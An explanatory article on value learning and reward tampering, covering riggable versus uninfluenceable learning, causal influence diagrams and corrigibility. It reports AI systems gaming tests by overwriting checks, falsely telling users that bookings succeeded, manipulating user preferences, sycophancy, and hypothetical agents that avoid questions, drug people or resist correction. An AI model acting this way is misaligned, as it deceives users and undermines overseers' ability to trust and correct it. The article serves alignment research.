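# Value learning proposals compared by whether the learner can manipulate its target

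## What it means for a learner to influence its own target

Value learning is any method by which an AI system infers from human behaviour, judgments or instructions what goal it should pursue. Researchers turned to it because a goal is hard to write down in full. Unlike a written goal, an inferred one depends on people whom the system can affect, so a system that acts while it learns may change the goal it infers.

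### Rewards, policies and ratings

Most of the literature uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. In current systems the policy is usually a large neural network, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers train a chatbot by giving the model a prompt, rating the responses it writes, and updating it so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

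The designer of an assistant that books travel and runs other errands on a computer for one user could write the reward function by hand, giving one point for each confirmed booking and subtracting a little for the price. Under that rule, a cheaper flight with a four o'clock departure and an eleven-hour layover scores higher than the flight the user would have picked. The designer adds a clause about departure times, and training exposes another gap. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe this cycle of writing a simple rule, seeing it exploited and repairing it as the usual course of reward design. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) calls perfect specification impossible in practice and notes that developers' own reports on recent frontier models record reward hacking, meaning behaviour that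 scores well but violates what the developer intended.

The alternative is to learn the reward function. After each errand, the assistant asks the user for a rating out of ten. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the assistant's policy trains on the predictions. The target is what the user wants, and the ratings are evidence of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which tracks the task the user has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent and the only one that training responds to.

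### Four things the assistant could change

Several steps lie between a finished errand and the assistant's reward. The user has preferences, forms a belief about what happened, and gives a rating, which software stores and converts into reward. The assistant's actions can influence every one of these.

A learner could influence its target by changing the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health turns out to satisfy her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but truly content. Her ratings are honest and well informed, but the preferences behind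 them have changed. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the earlier or the later Alice has authority over the assistant, which more ratings can't settle. Some changes of taste are also welcome, as when an assistant introduces its user to night trains. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises a less benign possibility, that systems which learn individual preferences might gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it.

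A learner could change the user's beliefs without changing their preferences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant tries to install software and the installation fails. If the assistant redirects the error messages so that they never reach the screen, the user sees a clean log, may well suppose that the installation succeeded, and prefers this run to one where the same failure was visible. The user still wants working software but has misjudged whether they got it.

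A learner could change the feedback itself. A user may know exactly what happened and have the same preferences as before, yet give a rating that misreports those preferences. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways for an agent that learns by asking questions to get the answers it prefers: choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using ambiguous wording or leading questions and, in extreme cases, bribing or threatening them. Ordinary pleasantness can have a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour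 agreeable answers. But the update included several other changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Finally, the learner could bypass the user and change the stored ratings, or the program that turns them into reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates to its reward function from the manufacturer and works out how to write its own. They thought the reinforcement learning agents of their day were mostly incapable of serious tampering. A more ordinary form of tampering has since occurred in the testbed of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). A language model being trained on coding problems could edit the function that tested its code, and it replaced the checks with print statements that always passed.

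A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. A full log of the installation corrects a false belief about it but would not help Alice, who already knows everything it would contain. Locking the ratings file protects only the file. In *Learning through Discernment*, for example, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small language models every night on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted. One judge, which the learning model could not alter, was a separate, frozen model that read users' reactions. On a benchmark where the simulated customers could not see whether their task was done, this judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. This can happen even when the record is accurate and the learner is not trying to mislead anyone.

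### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether an agent can change its target, or the evidence for it, depends on its permissions and channels of influence. Designers can often prevent an agent from changing a stored record, and restricting permissions is generally the simple way to do it. *From Rebound to Remedy* stresses that write access to the tests was granted for study and does not represent how production coding systems are usually set up. It is much harder to prevent an agent from changing the user. An assistant that talks to people will affect what they believe and how they feel, and an assistant that could not do so would be of little use.

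*Does the agent's objective reward the change?* Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's observed reward. If the travel assistant earned a fixed reward per errand whatever the user thought, it could still flatter the user, but flattery would not increase its reward. An assistant whose objective counts only the rating for the current errand has an incentive to flatter the user during that errand, but not to spend a year changing the user's tastes. An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and the environment, so it exists whether or not any trained system has found it.

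Only experiment or observation can show whether a trained system does influence its own target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built something close to the travel assistant. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, which influences users' beliefs, or to discourage the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which influences their preferences. The method explored only by random sampling, and replies that happened to please users became more frequent, so a system can come to exploit its raters without planning to. Because the users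 were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce from exploitable feedback, but not how much of that feedback real users would give.

A system might also act on the incentive in a stronger sense, by representing the process that scores it and choosing its actions accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It can't be detected from good scores, because a system that pursues the task itself behaves the same as one that pursues whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. They therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader would change its behavior. Using snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken without safety training, they fine-tuned one copy on documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task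 and another on documents implying that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. With a late snapshot, the copy trained on the task-completion documents broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy trained on the honesty documents did so 9% of the time. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model's beliefs about the grader therefore influenced its actions, but the test does not show whether it would also interfere with the grader if given the chance.

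A proof that an objective rewards manipulation does not establish that any deployed assistant manipulates its user. Good behavior does not rule out the incentive either, because the assistant may only lack the skill or opportunity to manipulate.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

Suppose the travel assistant thinks its user is as likely to care more about price as about comfort. Cheap tickets are easy to find, so if price matters more, it can expect to score 9 out of 10. Comfortable ones are scarce, so if comfort matters more, it can expect only 4.

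In one design, the user fills in a fixed questionnaire before the assistant books anything, and the assistant then follows the answers as well as it can. Its expected score is 6.5, the average of 9 for users who want low costs and 4 for users who want comfort, and nothing it does while booking changes which standard applies. In another design, the assistant words its own questions as it works, and its training credits it with the score under whichever standard the answers select. It can now ask, "You'd like to keep costs down, wouldn't you?" If nearly everyone says yes, its expected score rises to almost 9. Users who wanted comfort but said yes get a middle seat, and the assistant still receives the high score for their bookings.

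When an agent learns a reward function while optimising for it, the same policy gathers the evidence and benefits from what it shows. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning and optimising are usually separate stages, and that combining them makes the human's feedback a target for optimisation. Armstrong had already observed that an agent that learns while acting is the harder case, because its present values guide everything it does and so have many opportunities to affect the values it learns next.

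Learning the reward function before training the agent on it does not solve every problem. A reward function fixed in advance keeps whatever mistakes it contains. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one advantage of keeping a human in the loop is the chance to correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit. Separating the phases also does not correct users' false beliefs. If users rated the silent installation above the one with visible errors, the learned reward function rewards silence, and an assistant trained on it later will hide errors even though it can no longer affect the ratings. Carroll and colleagues add that a reward function learned at one moment may hold people to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown.

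Commercial practice often falls between the two designs. Users rate one version of a chatbot, and their ratings help train the next. Each version therefore influences the evidence used to train its successor, but it has an incentive to do so only if its training objective depends on what happens after the current round.

### Early history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own goal. As *Value learners & wireheading*, a later forum post, explains the scheme, the agent holds a probability distribution over utility functions (scores for whole courses of events) and updates it on the history of its actions and observations. To choose an action it considers each possible future, weighing it by its probability and by the utility functions it would then believe in. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,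 wrote a rule of this kind as picking the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

where *e* is the evidence so far, *w* ranges over possible worlds, *u* over candidate utility functions, and *C(u)* means that *u* is the correct one. The last factor is the weak point. The agent's verdict on what is valuable depends on which world it ends up in, and its own actions help to decide that.

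Armstrong's blog post *Cake, or death!*, from 2012 or earlier, describes an agent that avoids learning what it should value. The agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which is right. It already predicts that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, for a utility of half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would go out of its way to get the answer. The fault is that the agent's values change when it hears the answer but not when it correctly predicts it. Armstrong first proposed requiring that no action shift the agent's expected degree of belief in any utility function, an idea that later developed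 into the formal definition of unriggable learning.

In the comments on Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), one reader doubted that there was a problem to solve, arguing that an agent with ordinary probabilistic beliefs about what is valuable cannot distort them, just as nobody changes physical facts by managing the news. Armstrong answered that this depends on the rule for updating. If a thing is bad if and only if a human says so, an agent can keep it from ever being bad by killing all the humans. The reader replied that a sensible model would treat people's wants as the cause of what they say, so statements made under pressure would carry no weight. The objection is sound for a learner built that way. Another participant argued that safely defining such a target, a fact about people that the agent cannot touch, is far beyond early systems, and that it is much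 easier to specify an input field that the programmers control (a rating out of ten is one example).

### Six proposals

In inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant infers a reward function from behaviour. It watches the user book their own trips and works out what preferences would explain the choices. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes the user and the assistant partners in a game with a shared reward function, which only the user knows at the start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has people compare or rate a system's outputs, trains a reward model to predict their judgments, and trains the policy against that model. These methods overlap. Lang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback can be seen as a special case of assistance problems, the wider class that includes the cooperative game.

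The other three proposals mainly address the quality of human judgment. Recursive reward modelling uses assistants trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, whose verdict determines the reward. At each step, an approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, and leaves the overseer to weigh any long-term consequences.

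## Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A travel assistant that asks "You'd like to keep costs down, wouldn't you?" is choosing its own standard while appearing to learn it from the user. Armstrong and colleagues formalized this problem by stating two conditions on the rule that turns an agent's experience into a reward function. A designer can check both conditions on paper because they concern the rule, not the behaviour of any trained agent.

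### What counts as a learning process

The agent acts and observes in turn for a fixed number of steps, $n$. Its history, $h_n = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$, lists every action $a$ and observation $o$ in order. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after any partial history, and an environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after any action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior probability distribution $\xi$ over possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. A reward function $R$ assigns one number to each complete history.

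A learning process $\rho$ is a set of conditional probabilities,

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho),$$

where each entry is the probability that $R$ is the correct reward function, given that the agent's whole experience was $h_n$. The definition asks for nothing more. It admits an agent that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to provide, and then takes the writing as the truth. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, Armstrong defends the breadth of the term on the ground that people already call "ask your programmer" a learning process, although an agent can manipulate it.

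The agent tries to maximise its expected score under whichever reward function it ends up with:

$$V(\rho, \pi, \xi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

In the inner sum, the history is both what $R$ scores and the evidence about which $R$ applies. An agent can therefore raise $V$ by doing better at a goal or by arranging to have an easier one.

### Uninfluenceable learning

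The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward function $R_B$ favours banking and $R_D$ favours medicine. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and $R_D$ gives 1, whatever the history. The child takes a single action, asking the mother ($M$) or the father ($F$), and hears "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$). Either parent's answer settles the question, so the child is certain of $R_B$ after $MB$ or $FB$, and of $R_D$ after $MD$ or $FD$. The four possible environments are $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, with the mother's answer written first. Everything that follows uses this updating rule and varies only the child's prior.

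A learning process is uninfluenceable, for a given prior, if there is some $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every $R$ and every $h_n$

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The term $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is correct in a world of type $\mu$, and it does not depend on the agent's actions. The term $P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$ is the agent's ordinary belief about which world it is in. Experience therefore affects what the agent learns about the reward function only by revealing facts that were already fixed.

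Suppose the child believes that its parents agree, with $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ equally likely. Then a suitable $\eta$ exists: $R_B$ is correct in $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ is correct in $\mu_{DD}$. Asking either parent tells the child which world it lives in, and the choice of parent makes no difference. (Carroll and colleagues use "reward uninfluenceable" for a different thing, a setting in which no policy alters how a person's own preferences evolve.)

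### Unriggable learning

The weaker condition concerns averages. Reward functions can be added and scaled like ordinary numbers, so a learning process has an expected reward function after each complete history:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

A child split evenly between the careers has the expected reward function $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, which pays 5.5. A process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the quantity

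$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If any two policies give different results, the process is riggable.

Unriggability is a version of conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a reasoner's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. Armstrong illustrates it with a tossed coin that nobody has seen yet, where heads will mean one reward function and tails another. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain, but beforehand it gives each result even odds, so its average later belief is the same as if it hadn't looked. Looking is therefore harmless. An agent that turns the coin heads up breaks the principle, because it makes one reward function certain.

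Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If $\eta$ exists, the agent's expected reward function depends only on its beliefs about the environment. Under any policy, the average of the Bayesian beliefs the agent might hold after its next observations equals its current beliefs, so the policy does not affect the expected reward function.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the child thinks its parents answer independently, so each of the four environments has probability ¼. If it asks its mother, it will hear "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, so the expected reward function is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Asking the father gives the same average, so the process is unriggable.

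To see that it is not uninfluenceable, suppose that an $\eta$ did exist and consider $\mu_{BD}$, where the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor". A child that hears "banker" from its mother knows it is in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, with equal odds, and its updating rule makes it certain of $R_B$. Therefore

$$\tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB}) + \tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1.$$

No probability exceeds 1, so $R_B$ must be certain in $\mu_{BD}$. A child who hears "doctor" from its father could be in $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, so the same reasoning makes $R_D$ certain in $\mu_{BD}$. $R_B$ and $R_D$ cannot both be certain in the same world, so no $\eta$ exists. When the parents disagree, the right career is not determined until the child decides whom to ask.

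In a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, the researcher Ryan Carey suggested an analogy from medical trials. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects everyone. Unriggability is like a zero average effect of the agent's choices on its reward function, and uninfluenceability is like a zero effect in each individual case. With independent parents, asking the mother instead of the father changes the result from doctor to banker in $\mu_{BD}$ and from banker to doctor in $\mu_{DB}$, so the changes cancel on average.

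Finally, suppose the child is sure it is in $\mu_{BD}$. Asking the mother yields $R_B$ for certain, and asking the father yields $R_D$. The child therefore chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks its mother because $R_B$ gives ten times as much reward.

| The child's belief about its parents | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Kind of learning |
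|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal odds | ½ R_B + ½ R_D | ½ R_B + ½ R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently | ½ R_B + ½ R_D | ½ R_B + ½ R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

### How an unriggable process can go into reverse

Chess gives a worse example than the independent parents, which may seem harmless because the child gains nothing on average by picking one of them. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally also decides its reward function. If it plays white, it gets $R_W$, which equals 1 if white wins, and if it plays black, it gets the opposite of $R_W$. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it plays white but is rewarded if black wins, or vice versa.

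The swap leaves the probability of $R_W$ at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still always swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Unriggability fixes how often each reward function comes up but not when, so the agent can pair each goal with the situation where it is easiest to achieve.

An agent can also exploit timing. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post in which Armstrong worked towards the definition, describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. If the odds are even in both cases, picking at random doesn't change the average reward function. But it lets an impatient agent "learn" its goal without the human when the real answer is slow to arrive.

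### What the near-equivalence amounts to

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process $\rho$ with prior $\xi$, there is an uninfluenceable process $\rho'$, with a new prior $\xi'$ and a possibly larger set of environments, such that $\xi'$ predicts the same observations as $\xi$ and $\rho'$ has the same expected reward function as $\rho$ after every complete history. An agent's value depends on its learning process only through the expected reward function, so the same behaviour is optimal under both processes.

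The reason is mostly a matter of counting. There are usually far more possible environments than possible histories, so a mathematician who may assign any reward function to each environment has ample freedom to make the averages come out right. For the child with independent parents, the construction gives

$$\mu_{BB}: \tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D, \qquad \mu_{DD}: \tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B, \qquad \mu_{BD},\, \mu_{DB}: \tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D.$$

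If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$. The average of their reward functions is $R_B$, as the original rule requires.

These goals are strange because, in the world where both parents recommend banking, the supposedly correct reward function penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. The paper gives another assignment that works equally well: $2R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$, $2R_D$ in $\mu_{DD}$, and zero wherever the parents disagree, so in half the worlds nothing the child does affects the reward. The two assignments give different correct reward functions in all four worlds but lead to the same behaviour. The "facts" that such a process learns therefore reproduce the agent's behaviour without recovering anything the parents want.

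The device sometimes requires worlds that could not exist. Suppose both parents write their answers down before the child chooses, and the child sees both afterwards but obeys only the parent it picked. The child then finds out exactly which world it is in. If the parents disagree, that one world would have to make $R_B$ correct after asking the mother and $R_D$ correct after asking the father. The theorem still holds, but only after adding twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets probability 1/16, and the impossible ones offset one another so that the predicted observations do not change. The chess agent also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, which requires impossible worlds where deciding to swap changes how the coin lands. This counterpart also loses its games on purpose.

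New information also breaks the equivalence. In a later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong points out that the child's process is unriggable only because $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally likely. If the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker", asking her is worth 10 while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process becomes riggable. Armstrong contrasts this with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child approaches and gives its own answer. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities, but they have a single cause, so reading the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally. An unriggable process that is not uninfluenceable thus depends on the agent's ignorance, which makes it unreliable in a system that gathers information.

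### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now costs one point under both reward functions. Asking the mother is worth 9 under $R_B$ and 0 under $R_D$, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1, so asking the father is better whichever career is right. But the child will be scored by $R_B$ and get 9 if it asks its mother, and will be scored by $R_D$ and get 1 if it asks its father, so it asks its mother.

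A comment under an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, gives a similar example with higher stakes. If an agent gives a person heroin, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that heroin is worth 5 and asking permission was worth 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is worth two points more under both reward functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it compares the 5 it would assign to heroin after giving it with the 1 it would assign to asking after asking.

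Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty when some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the process could select. Their Proposition 6 is that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. The proof is by contradiction. If a rival policy always did better, one could set a threshold for each reward function that every outcome of the rival exceeds and every outcome of the agent's policy falls short of. When the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function and hence the same average threshold. The rival would then have the higher expected value, so the agent's policy would not be optimal. The guarantee is modest enough that the chess agent satisfies it, because a game thrown by white is worth nothing under $R_W$ but a full point under the opposite function.

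By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so an even blend of two functions becomes an even blend of their replacements.

The proof builds the relabelling from the last point at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions. For the child with disagreeing parents, it comes to this:

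- Replace $R_B$ with a function that pays 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father.
- Replace $R_D$ with a function that pays −1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father.

Asking the father earns one point more than asking the mother under both functions. The child still asks its mother, because it scores each choice by the function it would acquire from making it, which gives 1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father.

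The theorem does not imply that every agent with a riggable learning process loses reward. In the original example, the child loses none by asking its mother. But whether an agent loses reward depends on which rewards are attached to the outcomes, and a designer who is learning the reward function does not know those in advance.

### The gridworld experiment

To test how ordinary training works with these processes, Armstrong and colleagues put the example on a 4×3 grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 under $R_B$, is north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under $R_D$, is south. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither, it remains evenly split between the two reward functions.

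They trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained a counterfactual agent, whose target is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. They treated that target as correct and judged both agents by it.

| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | True value | Value for the counterfactual agent |
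|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either career | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent earns 9.5 because it asks the mother a question whose answer it can already predict. Its rule gives it $R_B$ only once it has heard her say "banker", and the round trip takes five turns. The counterfactual agent already knows what she would say, so it walks one square north without asking and collects 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Going straight north would have been better for the standard agent under both reward functions, so asking first is a sacrifice of the kind Theorem 7 describes.

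When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. If it asked, the best it could do is the stethoscope, worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split between the two reward functions, so it values the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Under $R_D$, the reward function it would have learned by asking, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the move. The earlier agent that would not ask its programmer about cake and death had the same fault. The parents' agreement doesn't help, because the agent can still choose whether to become certain of $R_D$ or stay uncertain.

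With independent parents, the standard agent goes to the father because he is nearer. It estimates its score as 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. This estimate is right when the father and mother give the same answer, which happens half the time. In the other half, the agent pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

This last process is unriggable, yet its agent fell further short of the counterfactual agent (by 2.55 points) than the agents with riggable processes did (by 0.4 and 1.0). The sizes of these losses depend on the distances and rewards the experimenters picked, and on their decision that the mother is the parent who counts. Still, the result is evidence against treating riggability as a measure of harm. The experiment adds little to the theory, since anyone can work out the optimal policies by hand. It does confirm that a simple learning algorithm finds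 them without any built-in tendency to deceive or avoid questions.

### What the definitions leave out

An uninfluenceable learning process can still have a bad target. A process that never learns anything satisfies the definition, and so does one that finds out what the mother wants and does the opposite. In Armstrong's example, one guard always lies and another always tells the truth. An agent that questions one of them at random and treats the answer as correct does learn, but half the time it learns from the liar. A more careful agent, which first works out who is truthful and commits to that guard's answer only when it is sure, has a riggable process. If it foresees an unwelcome answer, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or take control of the truthful guard and dictate his answer.

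A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that an agent can have an incentive to manipulate people even when its learning process is uninfluenceable. In the reader's example, an agent has a fixed reward function that counts its teacher's smiles. The agent cannot change which reward function it has, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher. The reader thought the approach was probably a dead end unless further constraints separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. The example is sound because the definitions cover an agent's influence over which reward function applies, but not its influence over the people whose reactions that function scores. A travel assistant whose fixed goal is a high rating would also count as uninfluenceable, yet it could raise its rating by flattering users.

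Whether a learning process is classified as riggable depends on how a designer describes the system. For any riggable process, one can write a single fixed reward function, $R^\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho) R(h_n)$, that leads to identical behaviour, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from $R^\rho$ alone whether the original process was riggable. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that may operate only with a patient's consent. If the AI expects the operation to help, it will try to persuade the patient. This looks like rigging the answer, but "operate if the patient consents" is a reasonable goal for a surgeon. Whether the persuasion is manipulation depends on what counts as genuine consent, which the formalism does not define.

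### The conflict with correction at run time

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Suppose the user of the travel assistant can switch it from a reward function that favors low prices to one that favors comfort after seeing a booking. By definition, the process is unriggable only if the switch is equally likely whatever the assistant books. But people make corrections in response to what a system does, so a correction that met this condition would serve little purpose.

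Small additions can have the same effect. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. Checking passwords is harmless, and so is asking users to enter them. But once the bot can write its own messages, it has an incentive to tell users the password while supposedly asking for it.

One way to prevent the agent from manipulating its target is to fix the reward function beforehand, including any mistakes in it. The other is to treat each correction as evidence of a fixed fact about what people want, as a reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* proposed. This second approach requires the designer to specify in advance how people's words and actions relate to that fact in every circumstance the agent might bring about. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that a clever agent cannot satisfy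 in an unintended way.

There may also be no fixed fact about human values for a learner to find. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader said that human values already exist, implicit in the algorithm the brain runs and prior to anything people do. Another replied that this is plausible for narrow values, such as having a pleasant time now, but that views about how the universe should go in the long run emerge only through reflection. On that view, an uninfluenceable process suits a travel assistant better than a system with a broad remit. Armstrong answered in the thread that almost all learning processes involving human interaction have trouble with rigging or influence.

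Many researchers would give up unriggability before giving up the ability to correct an agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility, the property of remaining open to correction, shutdown or modification, as an alternative to specifying the whole of human values. An agent with a fixed but mistaken target has a reason to resist such changes, because a changed agent will do worse by its current target. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method to remove that reason. The method elicits predictions of the reward an action would bring if the agent could block updates without penalty, and has the agent pursue the predicted reward myopically, one action at a time. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models given the method through their prompts. Under such a scheme, people's corrections can still depend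 on what the agent does, but the agent gains nothing by steering them.

Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" yet still easy to specify and modify. They do not define the phrase. A bound on how far an agent can shift its expected reward function would not be enough, because the agent with independent parents could not shift it at all and still earned less than half the reward it believed it had earned.

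## Designs that remove the incentive to change the target

A designer who cannot stop an assistant from affecting its user can still choose an objective that does not reward the assistant for doing so. Everitt and colleagues examined several such objectives and stated the conditions under which each removes the incentive to tamper. They prove their results mostly by tracing arrows through causal influence diagrams, a kind of graph.

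### Reading a causal influence diagram

In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the payoffs it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and its policy can depend only on that information. The arrows never form a loop.

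A very small diagram for the travel assistant would be

$$\text{message} \rightarrow \text{user's mood} \rightarrow \text{rating},$$

where the message is the decision and the rating is the payoff. The assistant can affect the user's mood, and the mood can affect the rating, so improving the mood may be a way to earn reward. If the designer pays a fixed fee per errand instead, no arrow leads from the mood to the payoff, and the incentive disappears.

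An agent can have an incentive to change X only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions through X to a payoff. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a precise definition for diagrams with a single decision. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$, and let $U$ be its total payoff. Then suppose that X alone took the value it would have had under some other action $a$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this substitution changes its expected payoff under every optimal policy:

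$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid \mathbf{pa}^A\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^A\,],$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^A$ is what the agent knows when it acts. Without a path through X, no choice of probabilities for the diagram produces this incentive. With a path, at least one choice does.

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, because an arrow permits one thing to depend on another without requiring it. For example, a user who rates every errand an eight and a user whose ratings change with their mood fit the same diagram, but flattery raises only the second user's ratings. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar exception for tampering. An agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by rewriting it, even though the path is still in the diagram.

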